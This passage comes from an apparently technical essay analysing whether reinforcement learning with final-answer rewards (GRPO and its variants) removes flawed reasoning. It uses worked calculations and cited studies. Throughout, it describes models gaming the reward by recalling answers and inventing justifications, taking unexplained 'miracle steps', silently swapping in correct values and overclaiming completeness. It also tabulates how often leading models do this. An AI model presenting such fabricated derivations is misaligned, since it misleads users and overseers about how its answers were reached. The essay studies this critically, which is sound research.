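where s₊ and s₋ are the average gradients of log-probability over the correct and the wrong rollouts. Without the division, the factor would be σ² instead of σ. As long as the group contains both kinds of rollout, the average of s₊ − s₋ doesn't depend on k, because k determines how many rollouts are correct but not which of the possible correct ones they are. The expected update for one question is therefore the true gradient times a positive number, and no step's expected credit changes sign.

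The division changes how much each question counts. In large groups, it multiplies a question's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) calls the effect a question-level difficulty bias. For a set of 215,608 problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that it raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

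Reweighting can matter for soundness if several questions share one choice. In the earlier example, the flawed step gained only if recall questions, those on which it led to a recalled answer, made up more than 77% of the set. The policy succeeds on 87.5% of the recall questions and 55% of the others, so dividing by the standard deviation gives the recall questions more weight and lowers the threshold to about 69%. If recall questions made up 73% of the set, the division alone would turn the sound step's gain into a loss.

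Small groups complicate the weighting further. On the same problems, with eight rollouts each, Bay and Yearick report that the rollouts all agree in 44% of groups, which therefore contribute nothing. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that groups whose rollouts disagree understate the advantage of a correct rollout on very hard questions and overstate it on very easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the division also amplifies noise on questions where the reward varies little.

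The original GRPO formula averages each rollout's terms over its own tokens, so a token in a 2,000-token rollout gets a quarter of the weight it would get in a 500-token one. Liu and colleagues point out that this favours short correct responses and penalises long wrong ones too lightly.

This can reverse a step's credit. Suppose a policy samples equally often between a sound opening that succeeds 60% of the time and a flawed one that succeeds 40% of the time. The mean reward is 0.5, so each correct rollout contributes +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. Suppose also that wrong rollouts after the flawed opening are four times as long as every other rollout, so their contributions shrink to a quarter.

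| Opening | Credit without length division | Credit with length division |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1 | 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1 |
| Flawed | 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 / 4 = +0.125 |

The flawed opening now gets positive credit, and more than the sound one, so it becomes more common even though it leads to fewer correct answers. This reversal can happen only if length varies with correctness. If the rollouts after an opening had the same length whether right or wrong, dividing by length would change only the size of that opening's credit.

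Liu and colleagues propose removing both divisions and call the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters with each method. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward's growth had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this lengthening and made wrong responses considerably shorter, while preserving accuracy. The team also found length division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. The token-level loss in Sullivan and Koller's theorem avoids most of the problem because it divides every token in the group by the same number, which one rollout's length changes only slightly.

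The effect on accuracy may be small in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested such variants for 80 updates on a model with 1 billion parameters. Removing both divisions gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. The two runs differed from each other by about as much as they differed from the standard method. This result concerns final answers, so it doesn't show whether the divisions affect the reasoning.

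**Clipping and repeated updates.** Training programs often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. After the first update, the rewards still reflect the step values of the old policy that produced the rollouts. Clipping limits the drift from that policy by comparing each token's current probability with its probability when it was sampled. A common rule ignores a token's contribution to the update if it would raise a probability that has already risen by more than 20%, or lower one that has already fallen by more than 20%.

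In the earlier example, a sound step with a value of 0.8 and a flawed step with a value of 0.3 are each taken half the time, so the mean reward is 0.55. If each step is a single token, correct rollouts through the sound step contribute 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 to its credit and wrong ones contribute −0.2 × 0.55 = −0.11, which adds up to +0.25. Once further updates on the same batch have raised the step's probability above 60%, the rule drops the positive part and keeps the negative part. The formula also multiplies by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, now about 1.2, so the step's credit becomes about −0.13. This limits the rise in the step's probability within a batch. The next batch starts with a ratio of 1, so the step's expected credit is positive again as long as it has the higher value.

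Clipping affects rare steps most. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the clipping limit at 1.2%, however good it is. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives and measures how clipping changes the update. Low-probability tokens dominate the gradient when there are few updates per batch. As the number of updates grows, these tokens' probability ratios vary more, so clipping removes more of them and common tokens dominate instead. This can change the direction of the whole update as well as its size.

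Clipping seldom applies if the policy changes little between batches. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) shows that the probability of clipping is at most √(2κ)/δ, where δ is the clipping range and κ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the new policy differs from the old. With a range of 0.2 and a divergence of 0.0002, clipping affects at most 10% of sampled actions. Clipping some actions need not bias the total, according to the same paper.

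Many programs also penalise drift from the reference policy, regardless of whether the steps are correct. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the ideal result of GRPO with this penalty and no clipping, for a policy that can represent any distribution. For a given question, each round multiplies the reference probability of every correct rollout by one factor and that of every wrong rollout by another. Under mild assumptions, repeated rounds converge to a higher success rate than the reference policy's. All correct rollouts have the same factor, so in this idealised case training on a question makes its correct answers more common but keeps the ratio of flawed positives to fully sound solutions the same as in the reference policy.

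## Do sound steps win if they lead to correct answers more often?

Premise 2 says that sound steps have higher values than flawed ones. Even if this is true on average, it doesn't follow that training drives out flawed reasoning, because some flawed routes may do much better than the average flawed route. A theorem by Wen and colleagues shows what we can conclude from the average. They count a whole chain of thought as correct only if its reasoning is logically accurate and complete.

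### The theorem and its proof

For a given question, let p be the share of sampled reasoning chains that are correct. Let α be the probability that a correct chain ends in the right answer, and β the probability that an incorrect chain does. Wen and colleagues make two assumptions. The first, logical coherence, is that α is greater than β. They justify it by arguing that models acquire strong logical habits from their initial training on text. The second is that the group of sampled chains contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for the mean and standard deviation of its rewards to be close to their true values.

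The mean reward is then

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages are

correct chains: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect chains: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

Since α exceeds β and σ is positive, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that the updates make correct chains more likely and that p rises monotonically.

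Suppose that 30% of chains are correct, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.2. The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Before the division by σ, correct chains have an advantage of +0.49 and incorrect ones −0.21. (The division scales every advantage on the question equally, so the figures below leave it out.)

The proof works for any property that makes a correct answer more likely, not just sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short". If long chains succeed more often, GRPO favours them, which they suggest could explain why trained models overthink simple problems.

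The theorem also supports weaker conclusions about individual steps than about whole chains. A chain with nine sound steps and one mistake counts as incorrect, and its sound steps get the same advantage as the mistake.

### An average over a class does not govern its members

Incorrect chains fall into two groups. In the first, the model recalls the answer and writes flawed reasoning to go with it. The second group contains all other incorrect chains.

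| Route | Share of chains | Success rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chains | 30% | 0.9 | +0.49 |
| Incorrect, recalled answer | 10% | 0.95 | +0.54 |
| Incorrect, everything else | 60% | 0.075 | −0.335 |
| All incorrect chains together | 70% | 0.2 | −0.21 |

The assumption holds, since 0.9 is far above 0.2, and the theorem's conclusion about the two classes is true. But recall has a higher advantage than correct reasoning. The negative average comes from the many failures in the other 60% of chains, and those failures do nothing to penalise recall. The theorem also applies to recall itself. Recalled answers succeed 95% of the time and all other chains 35% of the time, so by the same proof GRPO favours recall.

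A route has a positive advantage when its success rate is above the current mean. The argument is right that mediocre flawed routes fall below the mean as training raises it. A flawed route with a success rate of 0.5, for example, would have a positive advantage at first and a negative one later. But a flawed route never falls below the mean if no other route, sound or flawed, succeeds more often.

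Pooling questions can hide the problem further. GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same question, so α has to exceed β on each question separately. On an easy question, for example, 90% of chains might be correct, with success rates of 0.9 for correct chains and 0.95 for incorrect ones. On a hard question, 10% might be correct, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.25. Over both questions, α is 0.83 and β is 0.32, so the pooled rates satisfy the assumption even though incorrect chains have the positive expected advantage on each question.

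Wen and colleagues admit that their assumption of logical coherence can fail when earlier training leaves biases that are wrong but happen to yield the right answer. They think other techniques, such as learning from human feedback, may prove essential in such cases. The recall example shows that this admission is too narrow, because the assumption holds in that example.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the same gap between two success rates to model an unreliable grader, which passes good solutions at one rate and bad solutions at another. If good solutions pass more often, GRPO drives the share of bad solutions towards zero, and noise only slows the decline. If bad solutions pass more often, they take over. Here the checker makes no mistakes about answers, but we can still treat it as a noisy test of reasoning with pass rates α and β. The gap in the example is 0.7,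 so the model predicts that incorrect reasoning will die out, provided all incorrect chains have the same fixed success rate. The gap between correct chains and recall is −0.05, which reverses the prediction. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies imperfect tests for computer programs. It found no growth in wrongly accepted programs in three model families, as the positive gap predicts, but it similarly warns that averages are "the wrong resolution" for checking a reward.

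### Many policies tie for best

A policy that answers every training question correctly has an expected reward of 1, the maximum. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) state a theorem in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy that puts all its probability on correct outputs achieves the global maximum of expected reward. "Correct" here means that the checker accepts the output, so a right answer with flawed reasoning counts. A policy that always reasons soundly therefore gets the same expected reward as one that always recalls the answer and invents a justification, or as any mixture of the two.

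Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, treats invented reasoning as an example of an incomplete reward. The training reward covers the answer, and the missing component would cover the validity of the reasoning. Xu proves that a policy can be optimal for the training reward but strictly worse than another policy for the complete reward. This happens if the policy reaches some point where an action is optimal for the training reward and does better on the missing component than the policy's usual behaviour. The proof doesn't show that training will find a policy that invents reasoning, and Xu says only that a model "may" discover this strategy.

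Xu also shows that when two actions are equally good, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either one strictly better. A tiny bonus for valid steps could therefore select sound reasoning among tied policies. But a tiny length penalty, which Xu describes as a way to encourage efficient reasoning, could instead select a recalled answer with a one-line justification.

Without such an addition, which of the tied policies training selects depends on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, how gradient updates treat common and rare rollouts, and how parameters are shared across questions.

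### A reference penalty preserves the flawed share

With a reference penalty, training maximises the expected reward minus c × KL, where KL is the divergence from the reference policy and c sets the strength of the penalty. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives the objective and its exact solution for a binary reward. To derive the solution, treat the probability π(y) of each rollout as a free variable, with the condition that all the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, a small transfer of probability from one rollout to another can't improve the objective, so

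r(y) − c log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

must have the same value for every rollout. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/c ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. All correct rollouts have r = 1, so the optimum multiplies each of their reference probabilities by the same factor, exp(1/c)/Z. All wrong rollouts have the factor 1/Z. If one correct rollout was three times as likely as another before training, it is still three times as likely afterwards.

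In the example, 27% of rollouts are correct chains with a correct answer, 9.5% are successful recalls and 4.5% are other flawed positives. Together these make up 41% of rollouts, and the two flawed groups account for 34% of that total. The next table shows how these shares change as the penalty weakens.

| Policy | Accuracy | Correct chains | Recall | Other incorrect chains | Flawed share of correct answers |
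|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 41% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 34% |
| Optimum, c = 0.5 | 84% | 56% | 19.5% | 24.5% | 34% |
| Limit as c approaches 0 | 100% | 66% | 23% | 11% | 34% |

Correct reasoning rises from 30% to about 66%. It can't go any higher, because that is the share of sound solutions among the reference policy's correct answers (0.27/0.41). Recall also more than doubles.

This reweighting also raises β, because most of the incorrect chains that survive reach the right answer. At c = 0.5, α is 0.99 and β is 0.65, and in the limit both are 1, so the gap between them closes before flawed reasoning has been eliminated. Wen and colleagues instead expect β to fall during training as spurious routes to the answer become rarer, which would widen the gap that is supposed to drive out flawed reasoning. Neither prediction is proven for real networks, since the widening gap is a conjecture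 and the closing gap follows only if training reaches the exact optimum on each question separately.

The penalty also discourages the removal of flawed positives. Of all the policies that always answer correctly, the one closest to the reference keeps the 66 to 34 split, at a KL of log(1/0.41) = 0.89. Moving all the probability to sound solutions would raise the KL to at least log(1/0.27) = 1.31 without earning any more reward. In Xu's terms, the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the base model's existing habits.

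GRPO differs slightly from this calculation because its advantages change as accuracy changes. In the repeated rounds that Mroueh analyses, the odds of a correct answer (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) after each round are

reference odds × exp( 1/(c s) )

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards in the previous round, with a small constant added for stability. Starting from 41% with c = 1, accuracy goes to 84%, 91%, 96% and 99% in successive rounds. The flawed share is 34% in every one of them, since each round again applies one factor to all correct rollouts.

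Mroueh's theorems concern success rates. One of them shows that a trained network stays near the success rate at which this process settles if its accumulated deviation from the ideal policies is small. In an experiment with a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, average accuracy rose from 21% to 37.5%, and success rates on individual questions changed much as the formula predicts. Questions that the model never solved at the start barely improved. The experiment didn't compare the soundness of correct answers before and after training, so it doesn't test whether the flawed share of correct answers stays constant.

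### Without a penalty, common rollouts grow faster

Some training programs omit the penalty. To see what the gradient does by itself, imagine a policy that is just a table, with a separate logit for every possible rollout. If accuracy is J, the gradient of J on the logit of rollout y is

π(y) (r(y) − J)

For a correct rollout this is π(y)(1 − J), which is larger if the rollout is already common. For two correct rollouts y₁ and y₂, the logarithm of π(y₁)/π(y₂) therefore changes at the rate

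(1 − J) (π(y₁) − π(y₂))

The more common step pulls ahead, and at a given accuracy it does so faster when the gap in probability is wider. Lochab and colleagues prove a version of this for GRPO and confirm it with a small artificial policy that has three correct outputs. Probability eventually concentrated on the output that was most likely at the start. Rad and colleagues reach the same winner-takes-all conclusion for their model.

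This doesn't necessarily help sound reasoning in the example, even though sound successes outnumber recalled ones by 27 to 9.5, because the table contains individual rollouts rather than types of reasoning. There are many ways to word a sound derivation, whereas a recalled answer with a stock justification may come out almost identically each time. Suppose the successful recall is one rollout with a probability of 9.5%, the sound successes are either one rollout of 27% or 27 different ones of 1% each, and every remaining rollout has a probability of 0.1%. Following the exact gradient in very small steps gives these results.

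| Sound successes | Sound share of correct answers at the start | At 96% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One rollout of 27% | 66% | 99% |
| 27 rollouts of 1% each | 66% | 2% |

Both rows have the same shares, success rates and rewards, so the theorem of Wen and colleagues gives the same average advantages at the start. But in the second row, the total probability of correct chains starts to fall with the first update. Their final inference, that a positive average advantage makes p rise, therefore needs a further assumption about how updates change probabilities. The inference would hold if each rollout's probability grew in proportion to its own advantage, but probabilities don't grow that way in a table trained by plain gradient ascent.

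Small groups of rollouts add to the effect. In a group of 16, the recalled rollout appears at least once 80% of the time, but a particular 1% rollout appears only 15% of the time. A rollout that doesn't appear can't earn a reward. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, call this selection bias and prove that it also occurs with a reference penalty. A correct rollout that is more likely under the base model is at least as likely to gain probability as a correct rollout that is less likely. If the program could check every rollout, the probability of each correct one would grow by the same factor, as in the previous calculation.

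Both teams regard the concentration as a loss of diversity and propose rewards that favour rarer correct rollouts. These rewards could preserve the 27 sound derivations, but they would equally help a rare rollout that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning, because neither reward depends on the reasoning.

### Sharing parameters across questions

Unlike a table, a real network uses the same parameters to produce a method on many questions, so an update on one question also changes the method's probability on the others. The best reply to both results from defenders of final-answer rewards is therefore that a sound method that works on a thousand questions receives credit from all of them, while a remembered answer receives credit from only one.

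Extending the example to 100 questions with the same success rates shows how large the effect could be. One shared logit controls how often the policy uses the sound method on all of them, but each recalled answer has its own logit. Averaged over the 100 questions, the gradient on the shared logit is 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147, and the gradient on any one recall logit is 0.1 × 0.54/100 = 0.00054. The shared logit therefore rises 272 times as fast as each recall logit, compared with 2.7 times as fast on a single question. By the time the shared logit has risen by 4.6, the recall logits have hardly moved. If we also hold the logit for other incorrect chains fixed, the policy then uses the sound method about 98% of the time, and the flawed share of correct answers has dropped from 34% to about 0.5%.

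Neither earlier result holds after this change. The flawed share isn't constant, and a shortcut that starts as the most common correct rollout on its own question can still lose. A reference penalty would resist the shift, but a network that has learned one method for many questions may be unable to keep the old split on each.

However, the calculation assumes that the shortcuts are separate. Each answer is specific to its question, but the habit of recalling an answer and writing a justification around it could be general. If a single shared logit controlled that habit, its gradient would be 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.054, and the sound method's lead would shrink back to a factor of 2.7. Sharing a logit across questions favors methods that succeed on many training questions, whether or not they are sound.

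Sharing also changes the speed of learning, but not which policy scores highest. As long as recall succeeds 95% of the time and the sound method 90%, a policy that recalls every answer earns more reward on the training questions. The sound method might well improve enough to match recall's success rate, because practicing arithmetic or algebra on one question should reduce mistakes on others, but this is a conjecture about how networks learn.

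*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a very simple network, a transformer with one linear attention layer. Each question describes two separate chains of points joined by arrows and names a starting point. The network has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point, and it may write down other points on the way. The reward depends only on its final answer. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the task for all chain lengths in a single step, so intermediate steps are necessary. But several strategies can earn almost the full reward, such as following the arrows directly or wandering back and forth along the right chain until the network reaches the end.

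Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a network trained with policy gradients learns the direct strategy if enough training questions start near the end of a chain. The strategy then also works on chains longer than those in training. Without these easy questions, training is infeasible for long chains, and the network behaves almost as it did at the start even after exponentially many updates. So final-answer rewards can lead a network with shared parameters to a systematic procedure even though other strategies score nearly as well, but this depends on the mix of training questions.

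The losing strategy in this proof is inefficient rather than flawed. It wanders, but every move still follows an arrow given in the question, either forwards or backwards. The chains are also random each time, so there is no answer to remember. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where sound reasoning competes with a flawed shortcut that succeeds just as often.

For large language models, the argument from shared parameters remains a conjecture. The theorem of Wen and colleagues can't prove it, because the theorem treats each question separately, and they state that their framework doesn't guarantee generalisation beyond the training questions. Whether sound methods work on more questions than flawed ones depends on which shortcuts are available to a model and how many questions those shortcuts work on.

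## When do flawed steps lead to correct answers systematically?

A final-answer reward makes a flawed step less likely, on average, only if the step succeeds less often than the policy's other choices from the same prefix. Four conditions can close or reverse that gap:

- The model can reach the answer without its reasoning, by recalling or guessing it.
- The error doesn't affect what the question asks for.
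- A flawed rule happens to hold on the training questions.
- Later steps repair the error.

A flawed step can systematically lead to the correct answer on a single question, because GRPO samples many responses to the same question. If a wrong method happens to give the right number on that question, it will do so every time the model follows it there.

### Flaws in correct solutions

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with PPO and a final-answer reward, then classified the flaws in the reasoning behind its correct answers (*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*). They collected four responses to each of 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH500 and OlympiadBench). Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of flaw types. Four PhD students with substantial training in mathematics then read the responses,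 classified those that reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning, and described any that didn't fit the list. The team discarded five questions, four of them because the students couldn't judge the solutions confidently.

| Flaw | Count | Example | Why the answer is still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | x turns out to be 2 |
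| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 | The result, 1/4, is correct |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Checking n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for every n | The rule is true |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writing x = 1003 after confused working | The answer doesn't come from the working |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | It is equilateral |
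| Irrelevant errors | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of x = 5 | The question asks for the absolute value |

The counts add up to 131, though a single response can contain several types of flaw. The paper is named after miracle steps, but neglected preconditions, overgeneralisations and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131. In those cases the model relied on something that happened to be true but that it hadn't justified. Human annotators found flaws in 152 of 403 correct answers from this model (38%) when the team checked an automatic judge against them.

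### When the model can reach the answer without the reasoning

One of the questions that Mang and colleagues discuss asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab

A sound solution uses the inequality x + y ≥ 2√(xy) for positive x and y, with equality only when x = y. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 2√(2a) × 4√b × 2√(2ab) = 32ab. The two sides are equal only if 2a = 1, b = 1 and 2a = b, so the only pair is (1/2, 1). Claude 4 Sonnet instead found this pair by trial, reported that some alternatives had failed, and claimed that there were no others. The answer of 1 is correct, but a few failed trials don't rule out other pairs.

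Suppose a policy finds the answer by trial half the time, without proving it, and derives it from an inequality the other half. Trial gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the inequality gives it 70% of the time because the algebra can go wrong. The average is 80%. Relative to that, the unproved claim has an expected credit of +0.1 and the inequality has −0.1, so training makes the flawed method more common.

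A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so training can make guessing more common on questions the policy solves less than 25% of the time and less common on questions it solves more often.

Ding and colleagues found a matching pattern in existing models. Flawed positives were most common among correct answers to questions that a model rarely solved. They describe flawed positives as stepping stones that let a model reach correct answers before it can reason its way to them. But they compared different questions at one point in time, so their result doesn't show that a model's flawed reasoning on a particular question later becomes sound.

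Recall differs from guessing mainly in its success rate, which can exceed that of sound reasoning, as in the earlier recall example. To measure how often a model can produce an answer without working it out, Mang and colleagues told their model to give only the final answer. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations, to list its top 64 candidates. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw.

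Mang and colleagues think memorised answers from the model's original training probably contribute. They argue that guessing can't explain the results, because AIME has 1,000 possible answers and OlympiadBench answers include formulas and functions. A list of 64 different random guesses would contain the right AIME answer only 6.4% of the time. They also argue that the problems aren't easy, since the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones at the first attempt. This argument is weaker, because flawed positives come only from problems that the model sometimes gets right, and those may be much easier than average.

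They acknowledge that the link between miracle steps and memorisation is correlational, and that simplicity, guessing and rough estimation may also contribute. The probe also doesn't measure step value. A correct answer ranked 60th on the list would rarely appear in an actual rollout, so a jump to the answer could still have a low success rate.

A model that recalls the correct answer could in principle work backwards to a valid derivation, but the results in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) give little reason to expect this. The researchers gave four models the correct answers and measured how well the models found errors in written solutions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and error type, having the answer made no significant difference. When the models wrote their own reasoning, having the answer raised the reasoning scores of all four on one reading-comprehension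 dataset, but on grade-school mathematics the scores changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores cover qualities such as faithfulness to the question and grammar, so they are only a rough guide to validity.

### When the question doesn't depend on the error

Suppose a question states that x³ = 125 and asks for the absolute value of x. A model that writes x = −5 has made a mistake, but it will still answer 5, as it would after writing x = 5. If both steps lead to the correct answer equally often, the mistake has an expected credit of zero.

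Some answer formats hide larger errors. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a question about a probability m/n often asks for m + n. Mang and colleagues describe a case in which wrong reasoning gives 9/20, while the correct probability is 7/22. In both fractions, the numerator and denominator add up to 29, as they do in 12 other fractions between 0 and 1 in lowest terms. The wrong method has positive expected credit if it is also easier to carry out than the right one.

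An error can also come too late to affect the answer. A second published solution to the period-two problem described below comes from a model that the same team had trained with rewards for its reasoning. The model derived the correct answer, then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) while checking it. The answer was already settled, so the slip didn't change the chance of success, and its expected credit under a final-answer reward would have been zero.

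An error that is harmless on only a few questions still receives negative credit on average, but the credit is less negative than if the error were harmful on every question.

### When a flawed rule holds on the training questions

Suppose a question asks for the largest solution of x² = 2x. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 2, which is correct, even though the division is invalid when x is zero. If the question asks how many solutions there are, the same step loses x = 0 and leads to the answer 1 instead of 2.

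Suppose a policy divides half the time and factorises properly the other half. Factorising succeeds 96% of the time on both questions. Dividing succeeds 98% of the time on the first question, because there is less to write, but never on the second.

| Question | Expected credit of dividing | Expected credit of factorising |
|---|---|---|
| Largest solution | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Number of solutions | −0.48 | +0.48 |

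If the policy treats both kinds of question alike, division loses overall once the second kind makes up more than about 2% of the set. So a few questions that expose a flawed rule can outweigh many that don't, if the training set contains them.

One of the published solutions shows how a set of questions could miss a flaw. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up two units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The correct method is to undo all three operations six times. The model undid only one operation per round, so it reversed two full rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer because every two rounds return the point to where it was.

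For this final position, the same mistake gives the correct starting point whenever the number of rounds is a multiple of three, and a wrong one otherwise. If a training set contained only versions with three, six or nine rounds, the mistake would succeed as often as the correct method, and its expected credit would be zero. If having fewer operations to undo also led to fewer slips, the mistake's expected credit would be positive. If every number of rounds from one to twelve were equally common, the mistake would succeed at most a third of the time, and its expected credit would normally be negative.

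Unproved assumptions may lead to correct answers especially often on competition questions, because question setters like neat answers. For example, a triangle with a perimeter of 12 has the largest area, 4√3, when it is equilateral, so a model that assumes equal sides without proof gets the right answer. But assuming equality gives the wrong answer when the task is to maximize x² + y² for non-negative x and y that add up to 2. Setting x = y gives 2, while the maximum is 4.

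### When later steps repair the error

A model can also make a mistake, notice it and correct it. Take 17 × 6. Suppose the model correctly writes 10 × 6 = 60 but then writes 7 × 6 = 48, which would lead to 108 instead of 102. It makes this slip in 10% of rollouts and notices it with probability q. After a correct second step, or after a repair, it succeeds 98% of the time. If it misses the slip, it always fails. The slip then has an expected credit of

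−0.9 × 0.98 × (1 − q)

where 0.9 is the share of rollouts without the slip.

| Chance of repair | Expected credit of the slip |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.88 |
| 50% | −0.44 |
| 95% | −0.04 |
| 100% | 0 |

The slip never gains credit in this example, but its penalty shrinks as the model gets better at correcting it. The same reward also trains the model to correct it. After a slip, the correcting step leads to the right answer 98% of the time. If corrections are rare, that is far above the average, so the step gets a large positive credit. Training can therefore remove much of the incentive to avoid the slip by making the model better at correcting it. A length penalty would restore some of that incentive, because corrections take extra tokens.

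In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could repair a flawed partial solution. They took problems that the model solved in four attempts out of four, cut a correct solution short, and replaced the next part with a misleading passage. They then rewarded the model for still reaching the correct answer from there. The same model wrote the misleading passages under a different prompt, and earned a reward when they caused a failure. In one version of the training, the model also imitated its own repairs, which it wrote while looking at the correct and corrupted passages side by side.

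The table shows accuracy on grade-school problems after GPT-5 had inserted an error.

| Model | Before training | Final-answer reward only | With imitation of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 95.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 36.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 40.5% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 98.7% |

The test used only problems that the model solved in all four attempts when no error was inserted, so sound steps would have led to a correct answer nearly every time. Before training, an inserted error therefore lowered accuracy by about 85 percentage points. After training with the full method, it lowered accuracy by almost nothing. Training with the final-answer reward alone removed only part of the drop. Li and colleagues explain that successful repairs were rare at first, so many groups of rollouts contained none to reinforce.

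These accuracies count any correct answer, including one that the model reaches by ignoring the error and recalling the result. A separate test suggests that the models did learn to detect errors. Their scores on finding and explaining the first wrong step in a given solution rose from 12–18% to 87–95%. When shown their own wrong solutions, however, the fully trained models corrected only about 6–11% of them. An error on a problem that the model can't reliably solve would therefore still carry a substantial penalty.

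In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment with GRPO and no imitation. They trained Qwen3-4B on 500 competition problems, with or without a flawed first step provided, then tested it on 100 ordinary problems and 100 with a flawed first step.

| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed opening | Difference |
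|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% | 11 points |
| Ordinary problems only | 41% | 19% | 22 points |
| Mixture of both | 41% | 24% | 17 points |

If the two test sets are equally hard, ordinary training doubled the drop in accuracy caused by a flawed opening, because the model improved, but not at recovering from flaws. That would increase the penalty on the flaw, as defenders of final-answer rewards would hope. But each accuracy has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, and Amjith and colleagues say the overlap between the trained models rules out strong conclusions. Training was also light, with 150 updates and two rollouts per group.

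A defender of final-answer rewards can argue that a weak penalty on repaired errors is not a flaw. If a model writes a wrong sum, notices it and withdraws it, the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the mistake, and the reasoning as a whole may be sound. Mathematicians work this way too. Mang and colleagues accept this view when they instruct Gemini not to count self-corrected slips as errors.

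The objection is convincing when the model actually withdraws the mistake, but it shifts the claim from individual steps to whole arguments, and the original step is still invalid. A silent replacement also earns the same reward as an honest correction. In another of the team's examples, a model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct value of 73 on the next line with no explanation.

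### Flawed success in leading models

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading 2025 models on 32 questions, with one response per question, and human annotators read the results. The second column appears to show the number of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Correct answers | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
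| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions, because the team chose only questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Flawed reasoning was therefore known to reach the correct answer to every question in the set, and sound reasoning was not easy to find. In a question about two rectangles with corners on the same line, for example, all four models overlooked that the corners could lie in different orders.

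The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 5% to 31% for GPT-5 and about 30% to 67% for o4-mini. The annotators noted that o4-mini often left out steps, which made its solutions hard to assess and may have raised its rate. Still, the test shows that stronger models can reach correct answers through flawed reasoning on such questions.

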